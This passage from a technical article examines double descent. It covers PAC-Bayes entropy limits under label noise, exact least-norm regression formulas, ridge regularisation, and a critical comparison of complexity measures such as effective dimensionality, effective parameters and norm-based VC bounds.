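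Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, find much the same in deep networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. They assume that a small "teacher" network produces the clean labels. A student network can then fit N noisy labels with the teacher's weights plus roughly H(L) × N more, which is close to the entropy limit at one bit per weight. When the noise is independent of the input, the test error is near 2L(1 − L) for both the smallest interpolating network and a randomly chosen one, which may have far more weights than it needs. Extra width therefore does little harm in this setting. The result requires a training set larger than about the square of the input dimension, but not exponentially large. The true error is still lower than the smallest value that the entropy allows the bound to take.

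Most double-descent experiments add noise to the training labels but leave the test labels clean, so error rates on noisy labels must be converted to error rates on clean labels before they can be compared with the results. In the CIFAR-10 example, the error on noisy labels is 18% plus 0.8 times the error on clean labels. On clean labels, the bound's minimum therefore falls from 58% to 50%, the repeated-noise error from 32% to 18%, and the lowest possible error from 18% to zero.

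### Which assumptions the limit needs

The first assumption is that the prior does not depend on the training labels. If the prior comes from a network that has already fitted some of the noisy labels, the KL divergence no longer includes the information needed to fit them. A data-dependent bound can get below 58% this way, but it then leaves out the fitting of that noise.

The argument also assumes an exact fit, and real networks often stop slightly short of one. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that a model with training error r on k classes needs label information of at least the label entropy minus (H(r) + r log(k − 1)) per example. Combined with the general PAC-Bayes bound, which allows for training errors, this result means that stopping just short of an exact fit helps little in the CIFAR-10 example. The lowest possible bound is 57% at a training error of 1%, 53% at 5%, 47% at 10%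 and 37% at 15%. It reaches 18% only when training error is also 18%, so that the model can leave every wrong label unfitted.

*Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) analyses a learner that trades fit against simplicity by minimising λ times the model's code length plus the number of bits needed to list its training errors. At λ = 1, this sum is the total length of a two-part description of the labels. For λ up to 1, the worst-case error with unlimited data is 1 − 2^(−H(L)/λ), where L is the noise rate and H is the binary entropy. At 10% noise, this is 28% for λ = 1 and 48% for λ = 0.5. As λ approaches zero, the learner has to fit every training label, and for some priors its error approaches 100%. Manoj and Srebro avoid this because their prior, based on program length, can encode random noise at close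 to its entropy.

Zhu and Srebro show, however, that if λ grows with the sample size, for instance like its square root, test error falls to that of the best model with a finite code length. Simplicity-based learning therefore has difficulty with noisy labels only when it must fit the noise, and a model that does not fit the noise has not crossed the interpolation threshold.

The limit applies to bounds on the interpolating model itself. Some arguments instead bound a simpler model that does not fit the noise, then relate it to the interpolating model. The entropy calculation does not rule these out.

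### Why shape and level need separate tests

A bound can have a double-descent shape within the entropy limit. In the CIFAR-10 example, a bound at the level of guessing corresponds to a description of 20.3 kilobytes, the size of the 50,000 labels written out in full. If wider networks shortened the description towards 7.6 kilobytes, the bound would fall from 90% towards 58%. Lotfi and colleagues report a bound with a double-descent shape on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, and Wilson relies on that plot for the claim about tracking. However, a bound can match the shape of the error curve and still be too high to account for the size of the error.

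Even the shape may go wrong towards the end of the second descent. On its training images, an interpolating network disagrees with the clean labels 18% of the time. If it disagrees much less often on new images, its weights must carry information about which images it trained on, and that information adds to the KL divergence. Manoj and Srebro prove this for two classes. Their argument only uses whether the model agrees with the clean label, so it carries over to ten. Per example, the divergence must be at least

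0.867 + 0.18 ln(0.18/e) + 0.82 ln(0.82/(1 − e))

where e is the error on clean test labels. At e = 40%, the lowest possible bound is 62%. It falls to 58% at e = 18%, but then rises again, to 62% at e = 5% and 71% at e = 1%. A loose bound could go on falling throughout, since it has not yet reached these values. A bound close to its minimum would have to turn upwards while test error was still improving.

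This matters for Nakkiran and colleagues' informal account of the second descent. A large network that fitted the wrong labels but still predicted very well elsewhere would have a lower test error than one that repeated the noise on new data, but it would need a longer description. Description length would then rank the two networks in the wrong order. Manoj and Srebro mention that some real networks do seem to repeat the noise, in which case the reversal might never occur in practice.

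None of this applies when the images determine the labels, because the entropy is then zero. Real datasets contain some mistakes and ambiguous images, so their entropy is above zero, but the information needed to fit their labels can be far below 0.867 nats per label. If a bound for the networks that showed double descent on clean CIFAR-100 stays near 100% or rises with width, added label noise cannot be the reason, and it makes sense to examine the prior or the compression method next.

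## Least-norm linear regression, where the curve can be calculated

Linear regression is the simplest model with a double-descent curve. If the features are Gaussian, its expected test error has an exact formula at almost every size, and we can also work out most of the KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound by hand. We can therefore compare the test error with the bound without training a network or choosing a compression method.

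### The formulas

Each of the n training examples has p features, which are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Such features are called isotropic because their distribution is the same in every direction. An example with feature vector x has the label y = x·β plus noise of variance σ², where β is the vector of true weights. The training inputs form the rows of an n × p matrix X.

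The fit is ordinary least squares when p is below n and the least-norm solution w when p is above n. Lafon and Thomas prove that gradient descent started from zero converges to the same solution. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, and only one interpolating solution is such a combination.

The labels are real numbers, so error here means squared error. Test error is σ², which no model can avoid, plus the excess error ‖w − β‖². The expected excess error is

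σ²p / (n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2

σ²n / (p − n − 1) + ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) for p ≥ n + 2

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives a short proof for every finite n and p. Above the threshold, fitting the noise adds a vector to the weights whose expected squared length is σ² times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each entry is 1 divided by the squared distance from one training input to the subspace spanned by the other n − 1. There are p − n + 1 directions orthogonal to that subspace, so the squared distance is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians, and its reciprocal has mean 1/(p − n − 1). Adding the means of the n entries and multiplying by σ² gives the noise term. The same argument applied to the p columns of X gives the formula below the threshold. At p = n − 1, n and n + 1, there are at most two orthogonal directions and the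 mean is infinite.

The other term, ‖β‖²(1 − n/p), is the part of the signal that the fit misses. Since w is a linear combination of the n training inputs, it lies in the n-dimensional subspace they span. A random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space captures a fraction n/p of β's squared length on average, so the fit misses the remaining 1 − n/p.

With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

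| Features p | Smallest singular value of X, roughly \|√p − √n\| | Excess error from fitted noise | Share of ‖β‖² missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.9 | 1.02 | 0% |
| 90 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 110 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 9% |
| 200 | 4.1 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 21.6 | 0.11 | 90% |

Real features are rarely isotropic. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) proves the Gaussian case again as a teaching step and describes the features in that case as effectively white noise. However, the formulas don't depend much on the Gaussian assumption. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) get the same limits for large n and p with independent non-Gaussian features, and with features computed by a random one-layer network with a suitable activation function. They connect this to deep learning by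 explaining that a network so wide that training barely moves its weights behaves like a linear model with random features. This correspondence no longer holds once a network learns its own features.

### Near-zero singular values and the peak

The singular values of X measure how much the training inputs vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, write the error that causes the peak as a sum over these directions:

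Σ (1/γᵣ) (x·vᵣ) (uᵣ·E)

Here γᵣ is a singular value of the training inputs, x·vᵣ is the component of the test input along the direction vᵣ, and uᵣ·E is the component of the training labels' errors along uᵣ. If the training inputs hardly vary along vᵣ, the fit can only match those errors by using a very large weight in that direction, and a test input with a large component along vᵣ then gets a very inaccurate prediction.

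All three factors have to be large for the error to become very large, but only the singular values explain why this happens at p = n. The first training input always varies in a new direction, while each later one overlaps with earlier inputs and adds less that is new. When n reaches p, only one new direction is left for the last input, which is unlikely to extend far along it. Further examples add variation in the directions that had little.

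The second descent follows from the same sum. When p is much larger than n, the training inputs all have squared length close to p and are nearly perpendicular, so every squared singular value is close to p. The noise still occupies n directions, but each contributes about σ²/p, for a total of about σ²n/p. Hastie and colleagues explain that with more columns in X, the solution can spread the same labels over more coefficients, so its norm falls.

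Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on three small real datasets (life expectancy, California house prices and diabetes), varying the number of examples. Test error spiked at the threshold in all three. They then removed the factors one at a time. In one test, they set singular values below a cutoff to zero. In another, they projected the test inputs onto the leading directions of the training data. In the third, they removed the label errors by fitting a linear model to the whole dataset and replacing every label with its prediction, so that a linear model could fit all the data exactly. Each change shrank or removed the peak.

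The label errors E need not be random. A later version of the work, ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, lists missing features and a non-linear true relationship as other sources. This fits the earlier suspicion that the peak comes from mismatch rather than noise itself. The post also describes a kind of data poisoning in which shifting the label errors towards the direction with the smallest singular value raised test error by a factor of 10 to 1,000 without changing training error.

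The mechanism also appears in applied work. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstruct global sea surface temperature at 44,219 grid points from a small number of sensors and 100 spatial patterns. With plain least squares, the error usually spikes at around 100 sensors, one per pattern. The spike occurs only when a near-singular matrix amplifies either measurement noise or temperature variation outside the 100 patterns.

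The peak can move when the data are less regular. In *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, Li and Sonthalia (2024) construct cases where it occurs with fewer parameters than training examples, and argue that its location depends on both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors of the sample covariance.

### When the second descent goes below the first minimum

The noise term always decreases past the threshold. Whether total error drops below its lowest value before the threshold depends on what the extra features contribute.

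Suppose first that the true weights always have the same total length ‖β‖ and the model always includes every relevant feature. Hastie and colleagues show that the error is then lowest when p/n is close to zero, and the second descent never brings it back down to that level. If ‖β‖² is at most σ², least-norm regression above the threshold is always worse than predicting zero for every input. If ‖β‖² is larger, the error above the threshold falls to a local minimum, then rises towards the error of predicting zero as the fit misses more of the signal.

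This comparison is a little odd, since the task itself changes with p. It is more natural to fix the task and let the model use more of the available features. In their 2019 paper, Belkin and colleagues do this with D features in total, of which the model gets a random p. The features left out act as extra noise. The error rises from p = 0 to the threshold and then falls all the way to p = D, and the final value is the lowest of all if

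‖β‖²/σ² > D / (D − n − 1)

In their example, D = 100, n = 40, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. The total test error is 1.04 with no features and 0.67 with all 100. There is no first descent in this case, because adding a few random features to the empty model increases the error.

Belkin and colleagues repeat the example with the most useful features added first, using squared weights proportional to 1/j². By their formula, the best model now has 14 features and a test error of about 0.12. The model with all 100 features still has an error of 0.67, so the second descent ends far above the first minimum. They suggest that adding features in random order resembles typical machine learning, where features are plentiful and individually weak, while adding the most useful ones first resembles traditional science.

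Hastie and colleagues find a case more favourable to large models, in which the labels depend on a few hidden variables and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. Each new feature adds information about those variables, and averaging over many features cancels the measurement noise. For natural settings of this model, error falls continuously beyond the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. They note that neural networks behave similarly.

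In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, Bach (2024) also proves double descent for a fixed task, where the model receives a varying number of random projections of the input. So the curve isn't an artefact of changing the task as p grows.

### Ridge regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regression minimises the squared training error plus a penalty λ‖w‖². In the sum over directions, it replaces the factor 1/γ with γ/(γ² + λ), which is never larger than 1/(2√λ), so a near-zero singular value does little harm.

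Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that the best penalty for isotropic Gaussian features is λ = pσ²/‖β‖², regardless of the number of examples. With this penalty, more data never raises the expected test error. They prove a matching result for model size. When the task is fixed and the model receives a random d-dimensional projection of the input, increasing d never raises the expected test error if the best penalty is used for each d. Both results hold for every true weight vector and every finite number of examples.

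The difference is large near the threshold. For n = 100, p = 110 and σ² = ‖β‖² = 1, the least-norm solution has an excess error of about 11.2. The best penalty reduces this to about 0.64, according to a standard large-sample formula. Always predicting zero gives an excess error of 1.

The guarantee doesn't extend to all data. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a case with two features, only one of which comes with noisy labels. No single penalty suits both features, so even with the best tuning, error rises slightly, from under 8.157 with one training example to over 8.179 with two. In their experiments, tuning also helped in settings the theory doesn't cover. For the five-layer network on clean CIFAR-100, test error became largely monotonic in width when they chose the best weight decay for each width, which was not the same value throughout.

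In practice nobody knows σ² or ‖β‖², but Hastie and colleagues show that cross-validation (testing each penalty on held-out examples) finds the best penalty in the large-sample limit. For isotropic features, tuned ridge always beats the least-norm solution. When some relevant features are missing, tuned ridge can even have its lowest error around p = n, where least-norm regression is at its worst. In their hidden-variable model, however, the best penalty shrinks to zero when p is very large, so interpolation is best.

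### A PAC-Bayes complexity term for the same model

Wilson explains the linear case by saying that extra features leave individual weights less strongly determined. We can calculate the KL divergence for least-norm regression to check whether this makes the model simpler in the PAC-Bayes sense. The calculation is a worked example and does not give a complete bound.

The prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/p. With this scaling, a model drawn from the prior makes predictions of the same typical size at every p. Under this prior, the best ridge solution for ‖β‖² = 1 is the posterior mean.

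The posterior is a Gaussian centred on w. Above the threshold, the training inputs span n directions, and moving the weights in any of the other p − n directions does not change the training predictions. The least-norm solution has no component in those directions, so the posterior can match the prior there. Those directions then add nothing to the KL term, so the PAC-Bayes bound need not grow just because the model has more parameters.

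Moving the mean from 0 to w costs p‖w‖²/2 nats. Suppose the true signal is zero, so that the labels are pure noise. Then the expected value of ‖w‖² is just the noise error in the earlier table, and above the threshold the expected cost is

σ²np / (2(p − n − 1))

This falls towards σ²n/2 as p grows.

The other part of the KL divergence comes from the n determined directions, where the posterior has to be narrower than the prior. Let τ² be the average squared training error that the remaining spread adds. If the spread is equal in all determined directions, each contributes ½(τ² − 1 − ln τ²) nats, for any p. With τ² = 0.01, that is 1.81 nats per direction. An exact fit requires τ² = 0, which makes the divergence infinite. Below the threshold there are only p determined directions, so this part is smaller.

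For n = 100, σ² = 1 and zero signal:

| Features p | Excess error of w | KL from the mean (nats) | KL from determined directions (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 26 | 90 | 116 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 450 | 163 | 613 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 611 | 181 | 792 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 101 | 181 | 282 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 56 | 181 | 236 |
| no limit | 0 | 50 | 181 | 231 |

Like the test error, the complexity term peaks at the threshold and then falls, because both depend on the squared norm of the fitted noise. The prior was fixed in advance and the number of weights rose almost tenfold between p = 110 and p = 1,000, so the fall in the complexity term isn't built in by measuring test error.

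The KL divergence falls much less than the excess error. Between p = 110 and p = 1,000, the error drops by a factor of 100 and the total divergence by a factor of about 3.4. After that the error goes to zero, but the divergence levels off at 2.3 nats per training example. Doubling both n and p would roughly double the divergence and leave the error almost unchanged. The limit of 231 nats is almost exactly the information-theoretic minimum for describing 100 Gaussian noise values with a mean squared error of 0.01, which is (n/2) ln(σ²/τ²), or 230 nats. This is the real-valued counterpart of the entropy limit for noisy labels. There are also proofs of what bounds cannot do for least-norm solutions in particular.

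A true signal adds the same n‖β‖²/2 nats to the divergence at every p above the threshold. The complexity term therefore tracks only the noise part of the error, not the part due to signal that w misses. With ‖β‖² = 4, excess error rises from 3.01 to 3.71 between p = 200 and p = 1,000, while the total divergence falls from 482 to 436 nats.

The fall also depends on the prior. If every weight has prior variance 1 at all sizes, moving the mean adds very little to the total, but the determined directions add more as p grows. The total then rises from 421 nats at p = 110 to 526 at p = 1,000, with τ² still at 0.01. This prior is a poor choice, because its typical predictions get larger with every added feature. But it is valid, and under it the same least-norm solutions get more complex throughout the second descent.

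The divergence does not yet give a guarantee on test error, for two reasons. First, the bounds given earlier assume that each error lies between 0 and 1, but squared error has no upper limit. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes a bound by Pierre Alquier that allows unbounded losses, and a version of it for linear regression, but such bounds include a further term that depends on how widely the loss varies under the prior. Second, the bound would apply to the average error of models drawn from the posterior, which still have random weights in the p − n undetermined directions. These weights add 1 − n/p to the average squared error. At p = 1,000 that is 0.9, compared with an excess error of 0.11 for w itself. Because squared error is convex, a limit on the average error is also a limit on the error of w, but in this example it would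 be too loose to show how low the error of w is.

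## Complexity measures that replace the parameter count

In the least-norm example, past the threshold, the KL divergence fell while the number of weights kept rising. Many researchers expect something similar of neural networks. On this view, the parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, and under a better one the models in the second descent are simpler than those at the peak. The old advice to prefer the simplest model that fits would therefore still hold. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) argue that wider networks can provide "a better compression of the data" despite their extra parameters.

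A complexity measure can explain a fall in test error only if it captures simplicity without referring to test error, and if simplicity in that sense makes good predictions likely. Falling when test error falls is not enough, since test error itself meets that condition. So it matters whether someone designed the measure to fit the curve, whether it can be computed from the training data alone, and whether it appears in a proved bound.

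### The largest training set a procedure can fit

Effective model complexity (EMC), which Nakkiran and colleagues introduced along with their experiments, belongs to a whole training procedure T, including the architecture, the optimiser and the number of epochs. For data from a distribution D and a small tolerance ε, it is

EMC(T) = the largest m such that T, run on m examples from D, has average training error ≤ ε

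Their conjecture, which Lafon and Thomas restate as an informal hypothesis, compares this number with the actual number of training examples, n. Under the conjecture, any change that raises EMC lowers test error when EMC is well below or well above n, but can increase test error when the two are about equal. The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) explains that EMC is defined this way because a measure that captures double descent has to respond to the training process and the data as well as the architecture.

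The conjecture predicts where the peak will be. Longer training raises EMC and label noise lowers it, which fits how each moves the peak.

But EMC keeps rising after the peak. For least-norm regression on p features, it equals p, because the method can fit any p examples exactly but not p + 1 noisy ones. Under this measure, error still falls as complexity grows during the second descent, and the conjecture doesn't explain why. It also doesn't quantify "well above". Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, add that EMC is often impossible to compute, especially for over-parameterised models. To find it for a network that easily fits all of CIFAR-10, one would have to keep adding labelled images until the network could no longer fit them, and there might not be enough images.

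### Counting the directions that the data determine

Maddox and colleagues use a measure from Bayesian statistics, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in the early 1990s. It starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. The eigenvalues λᵢ of this matrix show how sharply the loss curves along each of a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. The effective dimensionality is

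N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

where z > 0 is a constant. A direction with λ much larger than z counts as about 1, and a nearly flat direction counts as about 0. In Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the same sum gives the amount by which the data shrink the total variance of the weights. It therefore counts, roughly, how many directions the data have determined.

Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18s of increasing width on CIFAR-100 and computed N_eff from the 100 largest eigenvalues, so N_eff could not exceed 100. They argue that the remaining eigenvalues contribute very little. With clean labels, the test loss showed double descent but the test error did not. Nakkiran and colleagues had seen a peak in test error in this setting, but they trained for 4,000 epochs instead of 200. With 20% label noise, the test error also showed double descent. In both cases, once training loss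 was near zero, N_eff and test loss both fell as width increased.

They also varied the depth and width of a convolutional network together, and found that networks with the same number of parameters could have very different test losses. Wide, shallow networks fitted the training data but had a high N_eff and a high test loss, while deeper ones had lower values of both.

The comparison with other measures is less one-sided than their conclusion suggests. The path-norm combines the products of weights along all paths from input to output. The PAC-Bayes flatness measure is 1/σ², where σ is the largest amount of Gaussian noise you can add to every weight before training error rises by 0.1 on average. A "magnitude-aware" version scales the noise to each weight's size. All the correlations below are with test loss, among networks with a training loss below 0.1.

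| Measure | ResNet18 widths, clean labels | Widths and depths, clean labels | ResNet18 widths, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Path-norm | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness | −0.84 | −0.86 | 0.66 |
| Magnitude-aware flatness | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The logarithm of the path-norm does at least as well as effective dimensionality in every column. Maddox and colleagues found it after searching exhaustively for a way to make the path-norm perform reasonably, and they consider it too sensitive to experimental details. Taking a logarithm doesn't change how a measure ranks the networks, so the rise in correlation from 0.56 to 0.94 only reflects a more linear relationship. Small networks had path-norms orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Correlations like these are weak evidence for choosing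 between measures.

The negative numbers matter more for PAC-Bayes. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to each of k weights moves the network a distance of about σ√k in weight space. Larger networks therefore tolerate less noise per weight, and 1/σ² rises with width while test loss falls. A PAC-Bayes bound that adds equal noise to every weight would have the same problem, unless training also left the weights of larger networks closer to the centre of the prior.

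### What effective dimensionality leaves out

Effective dimensionality (N_eff) follows test loss only among networks that fit the training data. Networks too small to fit it have low N_eff but high test error. This restriction is reasonable, because a generalisation bound has a separate term for training error, but it means that plotting test error against N_eff does not turn the whole double descent curve into a U.

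N_eff also depends on how the network is parametrised. A ReLU unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling does change the Hessian, and therefore N_eff, so Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parametrisation. PAC-Bayes bounds with a Gaussian prior on the weights also change under this rescaling, but each resulting value is still a valid bound on generalisation error, whereas N_eff is not guaranteed to bound it.

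Their reading of flat directions as unused capacity rests on experiments. In a network with 2,181 weights, they moved the weights a distance of about 10 along the 500 flattest directions, and the network classified every point as before. Moving the weights 0.1 along the three steepest directions changed the decision boundary substantially. In a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 weights, changes outside the 200 steepest directions left over 99% of both training and test classifications unchanged. The reading doesn't hold for every model, because in isotropic linear regression, random weights in the flat directions add 1 − n/p to the test error.

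Linear regression causes a more serious difficulty. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) point out in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that without regularisation z has to go to zero, and N_eff then becomes the rank of the training inputs. This rank is p below the threshold and n above it, so it cannot account for the second descent. Fixing z at a positive value doesn't help, because adding a feature never lowers any eigenvalue of XXᵀ and so never lowers N_eff. Maddox and colleagues do show N_eff rising and falling with test error in a linear model with 200 examples, but something else in that set-up must produce the fall, perhaps a change of scale as features are added.

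The earlier PAC-Bayes calculation gives the same picture, since the whole fall in the KL divergence came from the norm of the weights.

### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth and colleagues examined the horizontal axis of the double descent curve, which shows the parameter count. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments on trees, boosting and random Fourier features, and found that in each case the method of adding parameters changes at the peak.

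This is clearest for trees, where Belkin and colleagues first added leaves and then added trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately on 10,000 MNIST digits. With the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as the number of leaves grew. Adding trees while keeping the number of leaves fixed only reduced the error. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier. They found the same result for gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. In that experiment, Belkin and colleagues had first increased the number of boosting rounds and then averaged several boosted models.

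In linear regression with n training examples and p > n features, Curth and colleagues show that the least-norm solution is the same as ordinary least squares on n principal components, the directions in which the training inputs vary. The number of fitted coefficients therefore stops growing at n. Extra features only change which n directions the fit uses, and in the experiments they greatly increased the variation along the weakest of these directions. When Curth and colleagues fixed the number of components and added features, test error fell steadily. By alternating between adding components and adding features, they produced curves with several peaks, and second descents in models that never fitted their training data exactly.

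For trees and boosting, this is convincing evidence that the original curves combined results from two different experiments. The same conclusion does not apply unchanged to linear regression, where the pseudo-inverse gives the solution on both sides of the threshold and only the number of parameters, p, changes.

The two-axis analysis describes what that formula does. It is consistent with the singular-value account of the peak, but it does not imply that the peak is an artefact of plotting. Curth and colleagues do not study neural networks, and the width of a ResNet is also a single setting.

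### Effective parameters at test inputs, and the circularity objection

The second half of their argument replaces the parameter count. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, f(x) = Σ sᵢ(x) yᵢ, and statisticians call such methods smoothers. Curth and colleagues define the effective number of parameters as

p_eff = n × (average over a set of inputs x of Σ sᵢ(x)²)

A method that averages the k nearest neighbours gives each a weight of 1/k, so p_eff is n/k. For ordinary least squares evaluated at the training inputs, p_eff equals p.

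An interpolating linear smoother has to put all its weight on each example's own label at the training inputs, so p_eff there is n for every such model. Curth and colleagues therefore evaluated p_eff at test inputs, where it peaked at the switch in all three experiments and then fell. Test error plotted against it formed U-shaped curves. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10 by treating training as a series of small linear steps. The paper reports that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen inputs.

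Allerbo and Schön object that this is circular. If the labels contain independent noise of variance σ² and the weights sᵢ(x) don't depend on the labels, the noise in a prediction has variance σ² Σ sᵢ(x)². So p_eff is the average variance of the predictions, multiplied by n/σ². When the labels are pure noise, Allerbo and Schön prove that

expected test error = σ² (1 + p_eff/n)

In least-norm regression with isotropic Gaussian features, p_eff above the threshold is n²/(p − n − 1). This is n/σ² times the error from fitted noise, so a plot of that error against p_eff must be a straight line.

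Allerbo and Schön's conclusion that double descent can never appear under this measure, by construction, is slightly too strong, because their proof leaves out any signal in the labels. In the earlier example with ‖β‖² = 4, test error rises between p = 200 and p = 1,000 while p_eff falls from 101 to 11. But the peak at the threshold comes from fitted noise, and the measure necessarily moves that peak to the far end of the axis, so the U-shape doesn't independently confirm that the larger models are simpler.

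The measure could still be useful for prediction, because it needs test inputs but no test labels. Curth and colleagues tried it on boosted trees with different tree sizes and learning rates. Among the models that fitted the training data, those with lower p_eff tended to have lower test error, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

They also prove that a second descent cannot occur if the test inputs are the same as the training inputs and only the labels are new. Every interpolating model then predicts the old training labels, so all have the same error. Much of the early statistical work on the U-curve used this setting, which may be another reason double descent stayed obscure.

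### The norm of the weights as a limit on VC dimension

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue that classical theory explained the second descent all along. If linear classifiers on N features have to separate the data with a margin, and every input lies within a sphere of radius 1, their VC dimension h satisfies

h ≤ min(‖w‖², N) + 1

where w is the weight vector. For small models N is the smaller number, so h grows with model size. Beyond the threshold, ‖w‖² takes over and falls. For models with zero training error, they use the bound

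test error ≤ (3h/n) × (ln(n/h) + 1)

This shrinks roughly like h/n, faster than the more familiar √(h/n). Lee and Cherkassky illustrate the gain with h/n = 0.1, where they put the excess error at about 10% instead of 33%. Those figures ignore constants and logarithms, and their full formula gives 99% at the same ratio.

They tested the formula on distinguishing fives from eights in MNIST, using random features and 800 training images. Both the formula and the test error showed double descent, for least squares and for support vector machines, which maximise the margin between the classes. The formula also reproduced the effect of adding training data at a fixed model size.

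However, they chose the constants partly by looking at such curves. The worst-case theory has 4 where they use 3, and a factor of 2 inside the logarithm where they use 1. They also tried replacing the 3 with 1, which fitted clean digits better but gave values below the actual test error at 5% label noise, so that version of the formula is a model of the curve rather than a bound.

The condition on the inputs is a bigger problem. Lee and Cherkassky rescale each feature to lie between −1 and 1, but an input with N such features can have a squared length of up to N. For inputs within a sphere of radius r, the limit on h involves r²‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖². Their linear model with 2,000 features had ‖w‖² = 3.3 and a test error of 3.7%. For this model, the formula gives 10% if r = 1, but it exceeds 50%, the error rate of guessing, once r² is above about 9.

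Without the correction for r, the formula can give a false bound on test error. Suppose 100 training examples have coin-flip labels and 10,000 random features, each −1 or 1. The least-norm solution fits every label with a ‖w‖² of about 0.01. The uncorrected formula then gives an upper bound of 17%, although no predictor can average less than 50% error on coin flips.

For trained networks, Lee and Cherkassky measure complexity by the squared norm of the output layer's weights alone. They present this as a hypothesis for wide networks on well-separated data. With 2,000 hidden units, the squared norm was 2.3 and the test error was 3.1%. They also hold that VC dimension depends on the training algorithm, whereas it is usually defined as a property of a class of models. One can reconcile the two views by fixing a series of classes with increasing norm limits in advance and dividing the failure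 probability among them.

The norm is also an imperfect guide to test error in linear models. *The φ Curve* (2025) finds no double descent in linear and random-feature regression when test error is plotted against the norm. The curve changes direction at the threshold, and over-parameterised models have consistently lower test error than under-parameterised ones. Li and Sonthalia construct a case in which, with enough regularisation, test error changes monotonically with model size but the norm still peaks.

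### Similarity between feature vectors

Allerbo and Schön's own measure ignores the fitted weights. If a model represents two inputs x and x′ by nearly parallel feature vectors φ(x) and φ(x′), it can hardly treat them differently. They define complexity as

FC = 1 − average of cos²(angle between φ(x) and φ(x′))

over pairs of inputs. It is 0 when all feature vectors are parallel and close to 1 when most are nearly perpendicular. They prove that it rises with the degree of a polynomial model and falls as a kernel gets smoother. For neural networks, φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Because this changes during training, they average FC over the training steps, weighting each step by how much it reduced the loss.

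They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments and added others. For random Fourier features and random forests, FC rose with model size and the second descent remained. For neural networks and gradient boosting, FC eventually fell as the models grew, and the double descent disappeared when they plotted test error against FC.

Part of the neural-network result on MNIST may come from initialisation. Like Belkin and colleagues, the researchers reused weights from smaller networks only below the threshold, and the second descent began exactly where they stopped reusing them. But on photographs of cats and dogs, they initialised every network randomly. Double descent still appeared as they added hidden units, and it still disappeared when they measured complexity by FC.

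FC describes what a model could do, so regularising the weights doesn't affect it when the features are fixed. That makes FC hard to connect to the test error of a particular fit, and Allerbo and Schön prove no generalisation bound with it. The chosen average over training steps also gives little weight to the most complex stages, because FC tends to rise during training while the loss falls more and more slowly. If a network fits its wrong labels late in training, the average may largely miss the complexity this requires.

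### Whether the larger models are simpler

The measures disagree even in the least-norm example. The table applies them to 100 training examples with isotropic Gaussian features and coin-flip labels of −1 or 1. The limit on VC dimension depends on the length r of the feature vectors, and the table takes r² as p. For effective dimensionality, it uses a z close to zero.

| Features p | Excess squared error | EMC | Effective dimensionality | Effective parameters at test inputs | Limit on VC dimension | FC |
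|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 50 | 50 | 102 | 51 | 0.980 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 90 | 90 | 1,000 | 91 | 0.989 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 110 | 100 | 1,111 | 111 | 0.991 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 200 | 100 | 101 | 201 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 112 | 0.999 |

Only the effective number of parameters keeps falling for as long as the error does, and here it equals 100 times the error. The limit on VC dimension peaks near 200 features, twice the threshold, and then falls towards 101. It can't usefully fall much further because the labels are random, so a valid bound on classification error must be at least 50%.

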